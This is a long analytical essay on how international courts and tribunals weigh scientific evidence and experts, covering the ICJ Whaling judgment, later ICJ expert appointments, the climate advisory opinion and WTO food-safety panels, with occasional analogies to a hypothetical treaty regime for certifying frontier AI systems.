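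Almost everything therefore depended on the second step. Paragraph 88 lists the elements that the judges would examine:

- the decision to use lethal methods
- the scale of the killing
- the method of choosing sample sizes
- the difference between targets and catches
- the time frame
- the scientific output
- co-operation with related research

The Court also declined to judge the merit or importance of Japan's objectives, to decide whether the programme was the best way to achieve them, or to settle the wider argument about whether people should hunt whales at all. It gave no weight to officials' private motives, so the programme could be lawful even if an official hoped it would keep the whaling fleet in business. But the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could not kill extra whales to fund the research.

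### Why the sample size mattered

The clearest example of the test is how Japan arrived at a sample size of 850 minke whales. Its researchers wanted to know, among other things, whether the share of mature females that were pregnant was changing. They had to estimate this from a sample, and samples vary by chance. If 90 per cent of mature females are pregnant, a random sample of 100 will commonly contain between 87 and 93 pregnant animals. A fall of 1.5 per cent in one year is too small to distinguish from that variation.

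Researchers can get around the problem by sampling more whales each year, which makes each year's estimate more precise, or by continuing for longer, so that the yearly changes add up. Japan's research plan showed how many whales a year each option would require. These are the figures for detecting a fall in the pregnancy rate from 90 per cent.

| Yearly fall to detect | Whales a year over 6 years | Whales a year over 12 years |
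|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5 per cent | 663 | 87 |
| 2 per cent | 348 | 45 |
| 2.5 per cent | 210 | 27 |
| 3 per cent | 138 | 18 |

The sample sizes in Japan's table roughly follow a standard result for fitting a straight line to yearly data. The yearly sample needed is roughly proportional to 1/(*b*²*T*³), where *b* is the yearly change that researchers want to detect and *T* is the number of years. Doubling the length of the study should therefore cut the yearly sample to about an eighth, and halving the change to be detected should multiply it by about four. In the table, moving from six years to twelve cuts the sample from 663 whales to 87, a factor of 7.6, and moving from a 2 per cent fall to a 1 per cent fall over six years raises it from 348 to 1,617, a factor of 4.6. A longer study needs a much smaller yearly sample because it has more seasons of data and also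 gives the pregnancy rate more time to change.

The length of the study also affects the total number of whales killed. A six-year study that takes 663 whales a year kills 3,978, while a twelve-year study that takes 87 a year kills 1,044 but produces its result six years later. Someone who fears a rapid decline in the whale population might have good reason to prefer the faster study. The equation shows how many whales each study would kill, but not which study to choose.

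Australia accepted the equation and the calculations but disputed how Japan had chosen among the results. For the pregnancy rate, Japan's researchers recommended a sample of between 663 whales a year, enough to detect a yearly fall of 1.5 per cent within six years, and 1,617, enough to detect a yearly fall of 1 per cent in the same period. They made similar choices for five other subjects, including blubber thickness and the age at which whales reach sexual maturity, then settled on 850 whales a year as enough for most of the six. Australia argued that Japan had wanted about 850 from the start and "retro-fitted" the statistics to produce that number.

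The judges said they could not tell whether one research period or rate of change was scientifically better than another, so they looked for Japan's reasons for its choices. The plan gave some explanation of why researchers needed to detect a particular rate of change in the age at sexual maturity. The Court found no comparable reasoning for the other five subjects, although the choices kept producing totals near 850 whales. Mangel had testified that a smaller catch could achieve nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute him.

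Japan's explanations for the six-year period also changed. In its written case, it said that researchers needed at least three sets of data from each area, which they visited in alternate seasons, and that it was desirable to detect change quickly. At the hearings, it said that the period matched the Scientific Committee's six-year review of the programme. It then withdrew that explanation and said that the period matched the review of the IWC's procedure for setting catch limits. The Court objected that the plan gave no reason for the period and that Japan changed its explanation in court, but it did not find six years unreasonable.

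Japan had used a twelve-year period to calculate the sample sizes for fin and humpback whales. This was hard to reconcile with its main argument for the larger minke target, that JARPA II would model competition among the three species. The programme was due for review every six years, and at the first review useful data on fin and humpback whales would still be six years away.

Even over twelve years, by Japan's own calculation, researchers needed at least 131 whales of each of these two species a year to detect a particular change in the age at sexual maturity, yet the target was 50. Japan never said whether it had accepted less accurate results or had decided to look only for a larger change. Walløe added that most of the fin whales lived north of the research area and that the ships could take only smaller ones. The sample therefore could not be random, although Japan had itself named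 random sampling as a mark of scientific whaling.

This part of the judgment is convincing because the judges could see that 50 is less than 131 without choosing a sample size themselves. A court reviewing an AI certifying body could probably make a similar check. If the body's own analysis called for 10,000 tests and it ran 4,000, judges could notice the shortfall even if they could not say how many tests show that a system is safe.

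The criticism that Japan did not explain its choices is more open to question. A researcher can make a sound choice without writing down the reason, as the Court conceded in paragraph 195. But the Court made the quality of the explanation part of the legal test by holding that the evidence should allow an outsider to understand why the target was reasonable when smaller ones would have spared many whales.

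### Catches and publications

What happened at sea made Japan's explanation harder to believe. Its ships came close to the minke target only in the first season.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in 2005–06, 505 in 2006–07, 551 in 2007–08, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13; about 450 a year on average |
| Fin | 50, after two trial years at 10 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
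| Humpback | 50, after two trial years at zero | None |

Japan blamed its shortfall in minke catches on a fire aboard its main ship and on sabotage by anti-whaling activists. It had stopped hunting humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair, and the ship could not haul larger fin whales aboard. The Court accepted that sabotage could have reduced some catches, but noted that Japan had missed its target by a wide margin in the two seasons before the incidents it cited.

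Japan's response to the shortfall mattered more than the reasons for it. Japan maintained that smaller catches would still produce useful results if the research took longer or accepted less accuracy. This argument defended the programme, but it also suggested that Japan had never needed its target of 850 whales a year. Japan also said that it could study fin and humpback whales without killing them, which weakened its argument that it had to kill them. It had not revised its objectives or targets despite years of low catches.

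The Court found further reasons to doubt that JARPA II was reasonable when it compared the programme with its predecessor, JARPA. The two had similar subjects and methods, so new objectives could not easily explain why the minke target had doubled. Japan had also launched JARPA II about a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA. It said that waiting would have left a gap in the data. The judges thought this emphasis on continuity made the programmes look even more alike and supported Australia's theory that the priority was to keep whaling without a pause. They also cited a senior fisheries official, who had told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat".

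The programme's scientific output was limited. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. Japan also listed three conference presentations and eight papers for the Scientific Committee, but six of those papers were reports on the voyages.

The Court concluded that the evidence did not show the programme's design and implementation to be reasonable in relation to its objectives. Article VIII therefore did not protect the whaling, and Japan had broken the moratorium in every year in which it issued permits. The Court ordered Japan to revoke any existing JARPA II permits and issue no more. It did not forbid research whaling in general, and Japan began a new Antarctic programme in 2015.

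### Did the judges look too closely?

Four judges dissented from the main finding. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014), Owada disagreed with the majority about the basic character of the whaling treaty and how to apply it. He thought the judges should not have assessed the programme afresh. According to the summary of his opinion in *Managing Uncertainty* (2017), a law journal article that defends the majority's approach, he thought they should have asked only whether Japan's decision was arbitrary or patently "out of bounds".

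Japan had weakened this objection by accepting at the hearings that its decision had to be objectively reasonable. Many of the Court's criticisms also came from Japan's own calculations and expert, so the judges did not need a theory of whale biology of their own. But Owada has a point about the programme's output, which the majority called "limited" without saying how much a comparable programme would have published by that stage. The majority was judging what the scientists ought to have achieved, which comes close to assessing the science.

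In his dissenting opinion, Judge Abraham (2014) agreed that the Court was right to reject Australia's definition of scientific research. But he thought the words "for purposes of" required the judges to examine what Japan was actually trying to achieve. He also accused the majority of starting from a presumption against Japan. In his view, there was no manifest mismatch between the programme's aims and methods, and the sample size was not manifestly excessive.

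The court could have let Japan's target of 850 minke whales stand if it had intervened only against manifestly excessive targets. Walløe considered the number about right, and no one proved that it was scientifically indefensible. The majority rejected it because Japan had not shown why it was reasonable. If an AI treaty did not specify the standard of review, the judges would have to choose one, and their choice might decide the case.

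### Who had to prove what?

The dissenters' complaint about presumptions is closely linked to the burden of proof. Gaps in the evidence counted against Argentina, the applicant, in *Pulp Mills*, but against Japan, the respondent, in *Whaling*. *Managing Uncertainty* describes this as a seeming "partial reversal" of the burden in favour of the applicant.

Two lawyers, Nelson Coelho and James Harrison, debated the shift on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog (2015). Coelho took up the objection in Owada's dissent that international law presumes states act in good faith. Harrison defended the shift in his reply but acknowledged that critics could fault the Court for not explaining it. In a rejoinder, Coelho found Harrison's reasons sound but speculative, because the judges had never said they were reading the research exception as Australia proposed.

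There are good reasons to ask the authorising state for an explanation. Japan was relying on an exception to a general ban, and only Japan knew why its researchers had chosen a sample of 850 minke whales. Yet in Pulp Mills, Argentina had also argued that Uruguay had better access to the facts, and the Court had held Argentina to the ordinary burden of proof. The judges did not distinguish the two cases. One possible distinction is that Japan had made a formal decision for which it could be expected to have reasons, whereas Argentina was alleging physical harm to a river.

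If a court followed *Whaling* in an AI case, the certifying body would have to explain its decision, whether it had ended the monopoly or extended it. This might partly offset the disadvantage of a state outside the consortium, which would know little about how the body had tested the consortium's systems. It would also favour a body that documented its reasoning well, even if that reasoning was scientifically weak.

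### A test without a definition

In his dissenting opinion, Judge Yusuf (2014) thought the Court had asked the wrong question. He saw the case as one of treaty interpretation, and thought the judges should have assessed Japan's permits against Article VIII, the IWC's guidelines and the procedural rule in paragraph 30 of the Schedule. He considered "reasonableness" an outside standard, and did not think the Court should carry out a scientific review of the programme. In *Pulp Mills* he had wanted the Court to consult experts, which is compatible with this view because in both cases he objected to judges weighing scientific material on their own.

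But his alternative would not have decided the case by itself. The majority found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had complied with paragraph 30. It read the guidelines as calling for governments to consider non-lethal methods, but not as limiting lethal methods to a last resort. The judges still needed a way to tell whether the killing was "for purposes of" research, and neither text contained one.

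Yusuf is more persuasive on the missing definition. He doubted that a court could identify activities carried out for a purpose it had not defined. Gogarty and Lawrence develop this criticism, arguing that the Court did apply a definition of science while claiming to have none, because it treated stated objectives, systematic data collection and scientific staff as enough for the first step. It never explained why these features counted and others, such as peer review or novelty, did not.

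They also warn that a state could choose its objectives to suit the result it wants. In their example, a government studies how eating whale meat affects public health. The study requires dead whales, so killing them appears reasonable in relation to the objective. The second step would give some protection, since the government would still have to justify the number killed. But with an ambitious enough question and carefully documented calculations, it might justify a very large number. The Court had refused to judge the importance of the objectives, so it would have little basis for objecting.

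This is the most serious weakness of objective reasonableness as a model for AI. A consortium that set its own safety objectives could choose modest ones and meet them in an orderly way, or choose ones so demanding that it would always have a reason to keep its monopoly. The treaty itself would need to set the objectives, so that judges compared the certifying body's reasoning with a standard that neither the body nor the consortium had written.

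Gogarty and Lawrence also object that a state cannot know whether its programme is lawful until it has run for years and produced data. This is only partly true. The catches and publications did come later, but anyone, including a court, could have found several of the main faults in the 2005 research plan before the first ship sailed. Its target of 50 whales was below the required 131, and it gave no reasons for most of the minke figures.

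Another dissenter, Judge Bennouna, called the majority's assessment "impressionistic". Gogarty and Lawrence, who quote him, argue that the Court should have called its own experts to help it interpret "scientific research". *Managing Uncertainty* takes the opposing view. It accepts that reasonableness is vague, but argues that this gives judges a justifiable amount of discretion in difficult cases, and that the Court had long reviewed states' discretion under treaties in similar ways. It cites, for example, a 2009 judgment on Nicaragua's rules for Costa Rican boats on a shared river.

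The scientists William de la Mare, Nick Gales and Marc Mangel welcomed the ruling in *Science* in 2014, praising the Court's approach as a model for separating scientific questions from other interests. Their approval deserves some caution because Gales and Mangel had been Australia's experts and de la Mare had advised its legal team.

A definition of scientific research would have made the outcome of the next dispute easier to predict. But the judges would have had to decide what counts as science in general, when the three experts before them disagreed about some of the details. They could decide JARPA II without a definition because the programme failed even on a generous view of research, but they would need one for a programme whose sample sizes were justified and whose scientific value was in doubt.

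### Construction of a Road and Silala

The Court again heard experts under cross-examination in *Construction of a Road* (2015). Nicaragua complained that a road Costa Rica had built along the San Juan River was washing sediment into the water. Scientists for both sides agreed that it was, but their estimates of the amount differed. The Court did not choose between the estimates, because the road accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the sediment in the river. As with the phosphorus in *Pulp Mills*, the Court rejected the claim of significant harm because the contribution was a small share of a large total. Nicaragua won on a procedural point, because Costa Rica should have assessed the road's environmental impact before building it.

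The experts agreed even more closely in *Silala* (2022), a dispute between Chile and Bolivia over a small river that rises in Bolivia and flows into Chile. Howard Wheater, the hydrologist who had addressed the Court as counsel in *Pulp Mills*, appeared as an expert for Chile, so Bolivia's lawyers could cross-examine him. Experts on both sides accepted that old channels in Bolivia had increased the flow across the border, but disagreed about how much. By the end of the hearings, the two governments also agreed on most of the law. The Court held that most of their claims no longer required a decision, and it did not have to settle the remaining scientific disagreement.

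Cross-examination therefore had less effect in these two cases than in *Whaling*. No expert's concession damaged one side's case as Walløe's had damaged Japan's, and exchanging written reports had probably narrowed the disagreements before anyone testified. The procedure was still fairer than in *Pulp Mills*, because each side could question the people behind the other's figures. But the judges in the three cases never chose between two credible experts who gave contradictory testimony on a decisive scientific point. Judges in an AI case might have to, if one expert testified that the consortium's systems were under reliable control and another disagreed.

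## Experts and scientific bodies consulted by the Court itself

The ICJ has rarely used its power to appoint experts under Article 50 of its Statute, so its decision not to in *Pulp Mills* and *Whaling* was typical. Yusuf (2018), speaking as the Court's President in *Le recours à des experts désignés par la Cour*, counted four uses since the Court began work: two in *Corfu Channel*, one in *Gulf of Maine* and one in a boundary dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. A fifth followed in 2020, in *Armed Activities*. The experts in the earlier cases had narrow questions, which they could answer by visiting a coast, checking a bill or plotting a line. In *Armed Activities*, the Court asked its experts how many civilians had died in a five-year war and how much compensation was due for each death, and it rejected much of what they reported.

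### What a lookout could see from the Albanian coast

In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters while passing through the North Corfu Channel. Britain sued Albania, which had a duty to warn ships of any minefield it knew about. The case therefore depended largely on whether Albania had known about this one.

In December 1948 the Court asked a committee of three naval experts how the mines had been laid, and whether this could have been done without the Albanian authorities noticing, given how closely they watched the coast around Saranda. The experts went to Saranda, made observations and ran experiments. Both governments could suggest points for them to investigate and comment in writing on the results. The experts concluded that the Albanians must have noticed the minelaying if they had kept normal lookouts along the coast.

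*Separate Opinion of Judge Sebutinde*, written in 2020 when the Court next proposed to appoint experts, notes how heavily the judges relied on this conclusion. They also considered how Albania had behaved before and after the explosions, including its failure to investigate them. The experts had reported what someone on the coast would have seen, and the judges decided that Albania therefore knew about the mines and had broken its duty to warn.

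Albania had stopped taking part by the time the Court assessed the damages in 1949. With nobody to contest Britain's figures, the Court asked two members of the Royal Netherlands Navy to check the sums claimed for the *Saumarez*, which Britain had lost, and the *Volage*, which needed repairs. Twelve days later they reported that the claim was "a fair and accurate estimate", and the Court agreed. It sent Albania the report and received no reply. According to Sebutinde, the Court did not ask the two officers about compensation for the dead and injured sailors because it thought judges could assess that themselves.

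### A line on a chart and a sandy beach

The Court's expert had the smallest task in *Gulf of Maine* (1984). Canada and the United States asked a chamber of the Court to draw a single boundary between their seabed and fishing zones and to appoint a technical expert. They jointly nominated Peter Beazley, a former Royal Navy commander. He helped the chamber describe the boundary's coordinates and plot it on two nautical charts, and the chamber annexed his technical report to its judgment. Yusuf pointed out that Beazley did not have to establish any scientific fact, and that the Court would normally leave work like his to its Registry.

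The Costa Rica and Nicaragua case required fieldwork. The two states disagreed about where their land border met the Caribbean Sea, on a low, shifting coast at the mouth of the San Juan River. An earlier judgment had left the geography unclear. In 2016 the Court appointed two professors of geography, Eric Fouache and Francisco Gutiérrez, and asked them:

- for the coordinates of the point where the river's right bank met the sea at low water
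- for the coordinates of the land point closest to the border's starting point under a much older award
- whether any sandbank or other feature lay between the two points, and whether it stayed above water at high tide
- how likely the area was to change

A state's view of court-appointed experts may depend mostly on what it expects them to find. Costa Rica welcomed the appointment, while Nicaragua thought a site visit unnecessary but promised to help. Devaney notes that the two had taken the opposite positions in 2014, when Nicaragua proposed a neutral expert in a related case and Costa Rica saw no need for one.

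The geographers visited in December 2016 and March 2017 to see the coast in both the wet and dry seasons. In their 92-page report, they described their methods step by step, including an unsuccessful search for an old marker using iron rods, which would not go more than half a metre into the sand. Both states could comment on the report and question the geographers at the hearings. Costa Rica sent comments, but neither state asked to question the geographers. Judge Tomka asked the only question from the bench, in writing.

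The report found that no land stood above water off the coast, even at low tide, and that no channel still joined the river to a nearby lagoon. Neither state challenged these findings, and in 2018 the Court relied on them to rule that Costa Rica's territory extended to the river's mouth.

At the experts' request, the two governments supplied a speedboat, local surveyors and two people with picks and shovels. The Court could not have forced either state to let the experts in. It would also be unable to force access for experts it sent to test an AI consortium's systems, so the treaty would have to provide for that access before any dispute arose.

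In the same year the Court fixed the compensation that Nicaragua owed Costa Rica for environmental damage in the area. The Court had never valued such damage before, and the two sides proposed different methods, but it appointed no expert and held no hearing. It made its own "overall assessment". Judge Donoghue criticised this method as designed to avoid further fact-finding, and Devaney questions why the judges who had wanted experts to examine a beach did not want their help in valuing a wetland.

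### When the Court should appoint experts

In his 2018 speech, Yusuf gave two reasons for appointing experts. One was that scientists used to appear as counsel, a practice he thought had ended. The other, which still applies, is that a state will not call a scientist who might damage its case, so the judges hear two opinions that the parties have selected. Cross-examination shows the judges where the opinions differ and why, but they may still need neutral help to reach their own conclusion.

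He also set limits on the use of experts. Judges know the law and must interpret treaties themselves, even when a treaty uses scientific terms. He gave this as the reason the Court appointed no experts in *Whaling*, while acknowledging that some of his colleagues had disagreed. The Court also needs no expert on a point that will not affect the result. In a dispute over dams on the Danube, for example, the Court could reject Hungary's plea of ecological emergency without deciding whether the emergency existed, because Hungary had helped to bring it about.

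Yusuf thought experts would be most useful when the parties disagree about a scientific question that the Court must resolve, or when one party does not take part in the case. If the parties agree, the Court can usually do without experts. But he suggested an exception for the environment and other shared resources, where the law also protects people whom neither government represents. The same exception might apply to an AI monopoly, since ending it would affect many states that were not parties to the case.

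Yusuf concluded that the Court appoints experts only when scientific evidence is relevant and the parties have not adequately provided it. This is awkward because a party that has the burden of proof and too little evidence would normally lose. Yusuf recognised the difficulty, and warned that appointing an expert interferes with the burden of proof and must not favour either side. He was still President two years later, when the Court made this kind of appointment.

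### Armed Activities: the claim, the experts' figures and the award

In 2005 the Court found that Uganda unlawfully invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 1998 and occupied its north-eastern district of Ituri until 2003. Ugandan soldiers killed civilians, destroyed villages and looted minerals. The two governments failed to agree on compensation over the next ten years, and the DRC returned to the Court in 2015. It eventually claimed about $11.3 billion.

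In September 2020 the Court decided to ask experts about three parts of the claim. It asked them to estimate how many civilians died because of the war and to give the scale of compensation for a death under prevailing practice in the DRC. It also asked for the quantity and value of the natural resources that Uganda had unlawfully exploited, and the number, type and rebuilding cost of damaged properties. The experts were to use the case file and public documents, particularly United Nations reports.

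The DRC accepted the four people whom the Court proposed, while Uganda objected to three of them. The Court appointed all four in October:

- Debarati Guha-Sapir, a professor of public health
- Henrik Urdal, director of the Peace Research Institute Oslo
- Michael Nest, a specialist in conflict minerals
- Geoffrey Senogles, a chartered accountant

The experts delivered their report in about ten weeks. Both governments commented on it in writing, the experts replied, and counsel for both sides questioned each expert at the hearings in April 2021. No earlier experts under Article 50 had been tested so thoroughly.

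In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the International Court of Justice awarded less than 3 per cent of the sum claimed.

| Part of the claim | Claimed | What the experts offered | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to persons | $4,350 million, of which $4,046 million was for deaths | About 224,000 deaths (Guha-Sapir) or 14,663 (Urdal); $30,000 for each death (Senogles) | $225 million |
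| Damage to property | $240 million | The DRC's own figures, some of them reduced by 25 to 50 per cent (Senogles) | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $1,044 million | Estimates of the minerals, coffee and timber taken (Nest) | $60 million |
| Harm to the wider economy | $5,714 million | The Court did not ask | Nothing |
| Total | $11,348 million | | $325 million |

The figures for deaths differ so much because they measure different things. The DRC claimed compensation for 180,000 civilian deaths. It took a charity's estimate of 3.9 million "excess deaths" (deaths, including from hunger and disease, beyond the number expected at pre-war rates), rounded it up to 4 million, divided by ten for caution, and multiplied by 0.45 as Uganda's share of the blame. Guha-Sapir used 38 mortality surveys to estimate nearly 5 million excess deaths, then applied the DRC's division by ten and 0.45 multiplier,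 neither of which came from the surveys, to reach about 224,000.

The Court set her figures aside because the surveys, whatever their quality, could not show which deaths Uganda's unlawful acts had caused. At the hearing, she accepted that the deaths could not be attributed to a single cause.

Urdal counted only civilians killed directly in the fighting or in targeted attacks, using an academic database built mainly from press and charity reports. He found 14,663 such deaths in the whole country, 5,769 of them in Ituri. He told the judges that the total was "almost certainly an underestimate" and that nobody could calculate the margin of error. The database linked only 32 deaths to clashes involving Ugandan troops. But as the occupying power in Ituri, Uganda was also answerable for killings by armed groups there, unless it could show that its failures had not caused them. The judges therefore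 treated 5,769 as a likely minimum for Ituri and added an unknown share of the deaths elsewhere.

The judges concluded that Uganda owed compensation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths. They did not show how they reached this range, and in the same paragraph they said that the evidence did not allow even an approximate number. The upper end is close to Urdal's total for the whole country, but the judges did not say that they took it from him.

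The Court also did not say what value it put on each death. Senogles took his figure of $30,000 per death from the UN Compensation Commission, which handled claims against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait. The judges objected that this rate came from documented claims, whereas the Commission's simpler procedure had paid $2,500 for the death of a close relative, up to $10,000 for a family. At Senogles's rate, 10,000 to 15,000 deaths would have cost Uganda $300 million to $450 million. The Court awarded $225 million for the deaths together with all injuries, sexual violence, child soldiers and displaced people, so it must have valued each death at less than $30,000.

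His work on property fared worst. The Court had told him to use United Nations reports, but he relied entirely on the DRC's written case. He copied its numbers and values for private houses, and elsewhere applied percentage discounts that the judges found unexplained. He proposed cutting the $97 million claim for the national electricity company by 40 per cent, to about $58 million, which was more than the Court awarded for all property damage. The judges awarded nothing for the company because the government supervised it and could have produced better evidence.

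The expert work on natural resources was much more useful. The Court found the method convincing overall for gold, diamonds and coltan, a metal ore used in electronics. It also agreed that coffee should be included, but set compensation for timber below the expert's estimate because his timber calculations were rougher. The Court did not accept an expert estimate that had no data behind it, and the contrast suggests that an expert helps most when there is something to measure and a market price to apply.

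The Court's questions caused part of the trouble with the evidence on deaths. It asked Guha-Sapir and Urdal how many civilians had died because of the war, and they answered that question, but it needed to know how many deaths were legally attributable to Uganda. A court in an AI case could make a similar mistake by asking experts whether a consortium's systems are safe, when the treaty's end condition depends on whether the systems passed a particular kind of test.

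### Did the experts do somebody else's job?

Sebutinde had opposed the appointments from the start. The DRC had had five years since reopening the case to prove its losses, and had answered extra questions from the Court. In her view, the judges now had only to decide whether that evidence was good enough. She thought that asking experts to estimate the deaths, looting and damage again either helped the DRC fill gaps in its proof or gave the experts the judges' own task of weighing evidence and fixing compensation.

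From the earlier cases she drew seven minimum conditions for an appointment:

1. The question needs technical knowledge that judges lack.
2. The experts explain evidence that the parties have already submitted, without shifting the burden of proof.
3. The judges keep the decision for themselves.
4. The Court consults the parties and, as far as possible, obtains at least their acquiescence.
5. The experts are neutral.
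6. The parties can comment on the report.
7. The parties can question the experts before the Court reaches its conclusions.

The last two conditions would be met in 2021, but she had already said that they offered little comfort. The fourth was a problem because Uganda strongly objected. But it cannot be an absolute condition, or a party with weak evidence could keep neutral experts out of the case. Her second condition is also stricter than practice supports, since the experts in *Corfu Channel* and those on the Caribbean coast had collected new evidence on site.

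The International Court of Justice had already answered part of her objection. According to its press release *The Court to arrange for an expert opinion* (2020), the order did not prejudge the amount due or limit either side's right to submit evidence. Judge Cançado Trindade thought the Court should have appointed experts much earlier, because the victims had been waiting since 2005.

The judges made the decision themselves, rejecting many of the experts' figures and dismissing several claims for lack of evidence. The experts' work also did not help only the DRC. Urdal's count of deaths was less than a tenth of the number the DRC claimed, and Uganda itself had cited the same database as a neutral source.

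Her point about gaps is harder to dismiss. The DRC had submitted forms recording only 5,440 deaths, most of them without the victim's name, and the Court gave them very little weight. If the judges had applied the burden of proof as in *Pulp Mills*, the claim for deaths might have failed altogether. Instead, they based an award on Urdal's analysis and United Nations reports. They justified this leniency mainly on the grounds that the war had destroyed records and Uganda had controlled Ituri during the killings. They also held that proving the amount of harm requires less certainty than proving responsibility, which the Court had already established in 2005.

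This reasoning would not automatically apply to an end condition. No earlier judgment would have established that the condition was met, so the experts would be helping to decide the main question. But a state outside the consortium might have as little access to the evidence as the DRC had in occupied Ituri, which would be a good reason for the Court to appoint experts.

### Advisers whom the parties never meet

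The undisclosed experts whom Sir Robert Jennings described advise the judges without any order under Article 50. They are known in French as *experts fantômes* (ghost experts), but Yusuf told the General Assembly's legal committee that they were neither "ghosts" nor "experts". He said they were temporary Registry officials who helped the Court put its decisions into concrete form and gave individual judges information on request. Since they submitted no reports, there was nothing to send to the parties for comment.

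The defence is adequate for some of this work. If the judges have decided where a boundary runs, a cartographer who calculates the coordinates does much the same job as Beazley, and the parties lose little by not meeting her. But giving judges information on request could cover almost anything, including whether a party's model of a river is any good. The lack of a written report makes this worse, because a mistake made in conversation leaves no written record for anyone to correct.

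Devaney makes a similar objection to Judge Bennouna's account of these advisers. Bennouna called them "merely assistants to the Registrar" but described them explaining disputed scientific points to judges, which Devaney considers the job of a court-appointed expert. The parties cannot challenge the advisers' competence or bias, and do not know which questions the judges asked them. Devaney also rejects the compromise of allowing secret advice on marginal points, because the judges alone decide which points are marginal and the parties cannot see which ones they chose.

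Devaney proposed two practice directions, which are short procedural guides for states that the Court can issue without amending its Statute or Rules. One would require scientists who testify for a party to be independent of it and to have had no part in drafting its written case. The other would cover the Court's own experts. The judges would first consult the parties on whether an expert was needed and what to ask. A party could object to a candidate for incompetence or a conflict of interest, or because someone else would be more suitable, but could not block the appointment. The parties would have to give the expert reasonable access, and could question and comment on the result. The expert's task could not include anything that was for the judges to decide.

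The Court appears to have adopted neither text. But in *Armed Activities* it followed much of the second by consulting both governments, inviting objections to the candidates and letting counsel question the experts. A formal direction would still be useful, because under the present Rules a future bench could refuse to allow questions.

### The climate opinion and the IPCC

In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. For the science, the Court relied on a standing body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), instead of appointing experts. The IPCC is an organisation of governments for which scientists periodically review the published research. On 26 November 2024, shortly before the hearings opened, the judges also met current and former IPCC authors to better understand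 the main findings of the panel's reports.

The Court announced this meeting, so the scientists were not undisclosed experts. But it was not a hearing, and states could not cross-examine them. That would have been a serious defect if the Court's conclusions had depended on a disputed answer.

In its opinion of 23 July 2025, the Court relied mainly on the IPCC's reports for the causes and effects of climate change. It noted that the participants agreed that these reports were the best available science. The judges could therefore concentrate on the law, such as what the Paris Agreement requires of its parties and how a state meets its duty of due diligence.

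This worked largely because the governments had already accepted the science. They belong to the IPCC and approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so a state that rejected the main findings in court would have contradicted a text it had helped approve. States also had less reason to dispute the facts because the opinion would not bind them and the Court was not deciding whether any particular state had broken the law or owed compensation.

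The opinion is therefore weak evidence that judges can handle contested science. The Court left the question of whether a given state's emissions had caused a given harm to be decided case by case. Guha-Sapir's estimate failed on that kind of question in *Armed Activities*, because a large total could not show what one state had caused. The Court also did not have to decide whether a finding that the IPCC rates "medium confidence" would be enough to prove a disputed fact against a state.

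A scientific panel on AI could give a court similar help with an end condition if governments had endorsed its methods and findings before the dispute began. That endorsement would be harder to get than it is for climate science. A finding that frontier AI could be reliably controlled might end the monopoly, so states that wanted to keep the monopoly would have a strong reason to withhold their approval. If the panel required consensus, those states could block the finding. If it could decide by majority, the outvoted states would bring their own scientists to court, and the judges would again have to choose between experts.

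## Tribunals that send technical questions to experts

Some international procedures give experts a regular role, whereas the ICJ decides case by case whether to consult one. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels routinely take scientific advice in food safety disputes. The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan allows an engineer to give a binding ruling on a dam's design.

### How a WTO panel consults scientists

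A WTO dispute goes first to a panel, usually of three people. Until December 2019 the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, which then stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

Many international disputes over science arise under the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. A government may set stricter rules than the international standard, but Article 5.1 requires it to base them on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 allows provisional rules where the evidence is insufficient. *Of apples and oranges and hormones in beef*, a journal article on these cases, quotes Article 11.2, under which a panel facing scientific or technical issues "should seek advice from experts" it chooses in consultation with the parties.

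Panels have generally consulted individual scientists rather than asking a group for a joint report. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The panel collects names, mostly from international scientific bodies. Candidates disclose their interests, and the parties can object to them.
2. The panel selects the experts and sends them written questions, after letting the parties comment on a draft.
3. Each expert answers separately, within his or her own field, and the parties comment on the answers.
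4. The experts meet the panel and the parties together. Both sides can question them, and the experts can respond to one another.
5. The panel writes its ruling. The experts have no vote.

The ICJ followed a similar course in *Armed Activities*, but its judges had to decide on each step as they went, whereas parties at the WTO know the steps in advance. Before a WTO panel relies on any of the scientists' answers, the parties also hear how much the scientists, whom neither side selected, disagree with each other.

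### Hormones in beef and the experts who judged their own work

In the 1980s the European Communities banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used the hormones widely, challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996 and won. George Lucier, one of the scientists the first panel consulted, estimated that of every million women, about 110,000 would develop breast cancer, one of them from eating beef from treated animals. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight in 1998 because Lucier had not based it on studies of hormone residues in meat. But it accepted that a government may act on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected sources".

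The EC kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs. In 2003 the EC adopted a revised ban supported by new studies, said it now complied, and asked for the tariffs to end. When the tariffs continued, it started a second case, *Continued Suspension*.

The second panel consulted six scientists. Two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had helped evaluate the same hormones for JECFA, an expert committee of two United Nations agencies. JECFA had concluded that the meat was safe if farmers used the hormones properly, and the EC's new assessment criticised its work. The EC objected to both men, but the panel consulted them anyway and found that the revised ban still lacked an adequate scientific basis.

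The WTO's Appellate Body reversed those findings in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations* (October 2008). It held that the panel had acted improperly in consulting the two scientists, since they had been directly involved in the evaluations that the EC was disputing. According to a WTO news item (2008), the EC took this to mean that a government challenging an international standard does not have to accept the people who wrote it as the panel's advisers.

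The Appellate Body found too many flaws in the panel's work to finish the analysis itself, so almost four years of litigation ended without a ruling on whether the revised ban was lawful. The EC and the United States settled in 2009 by agreeing on a quota for hormone-free beef.

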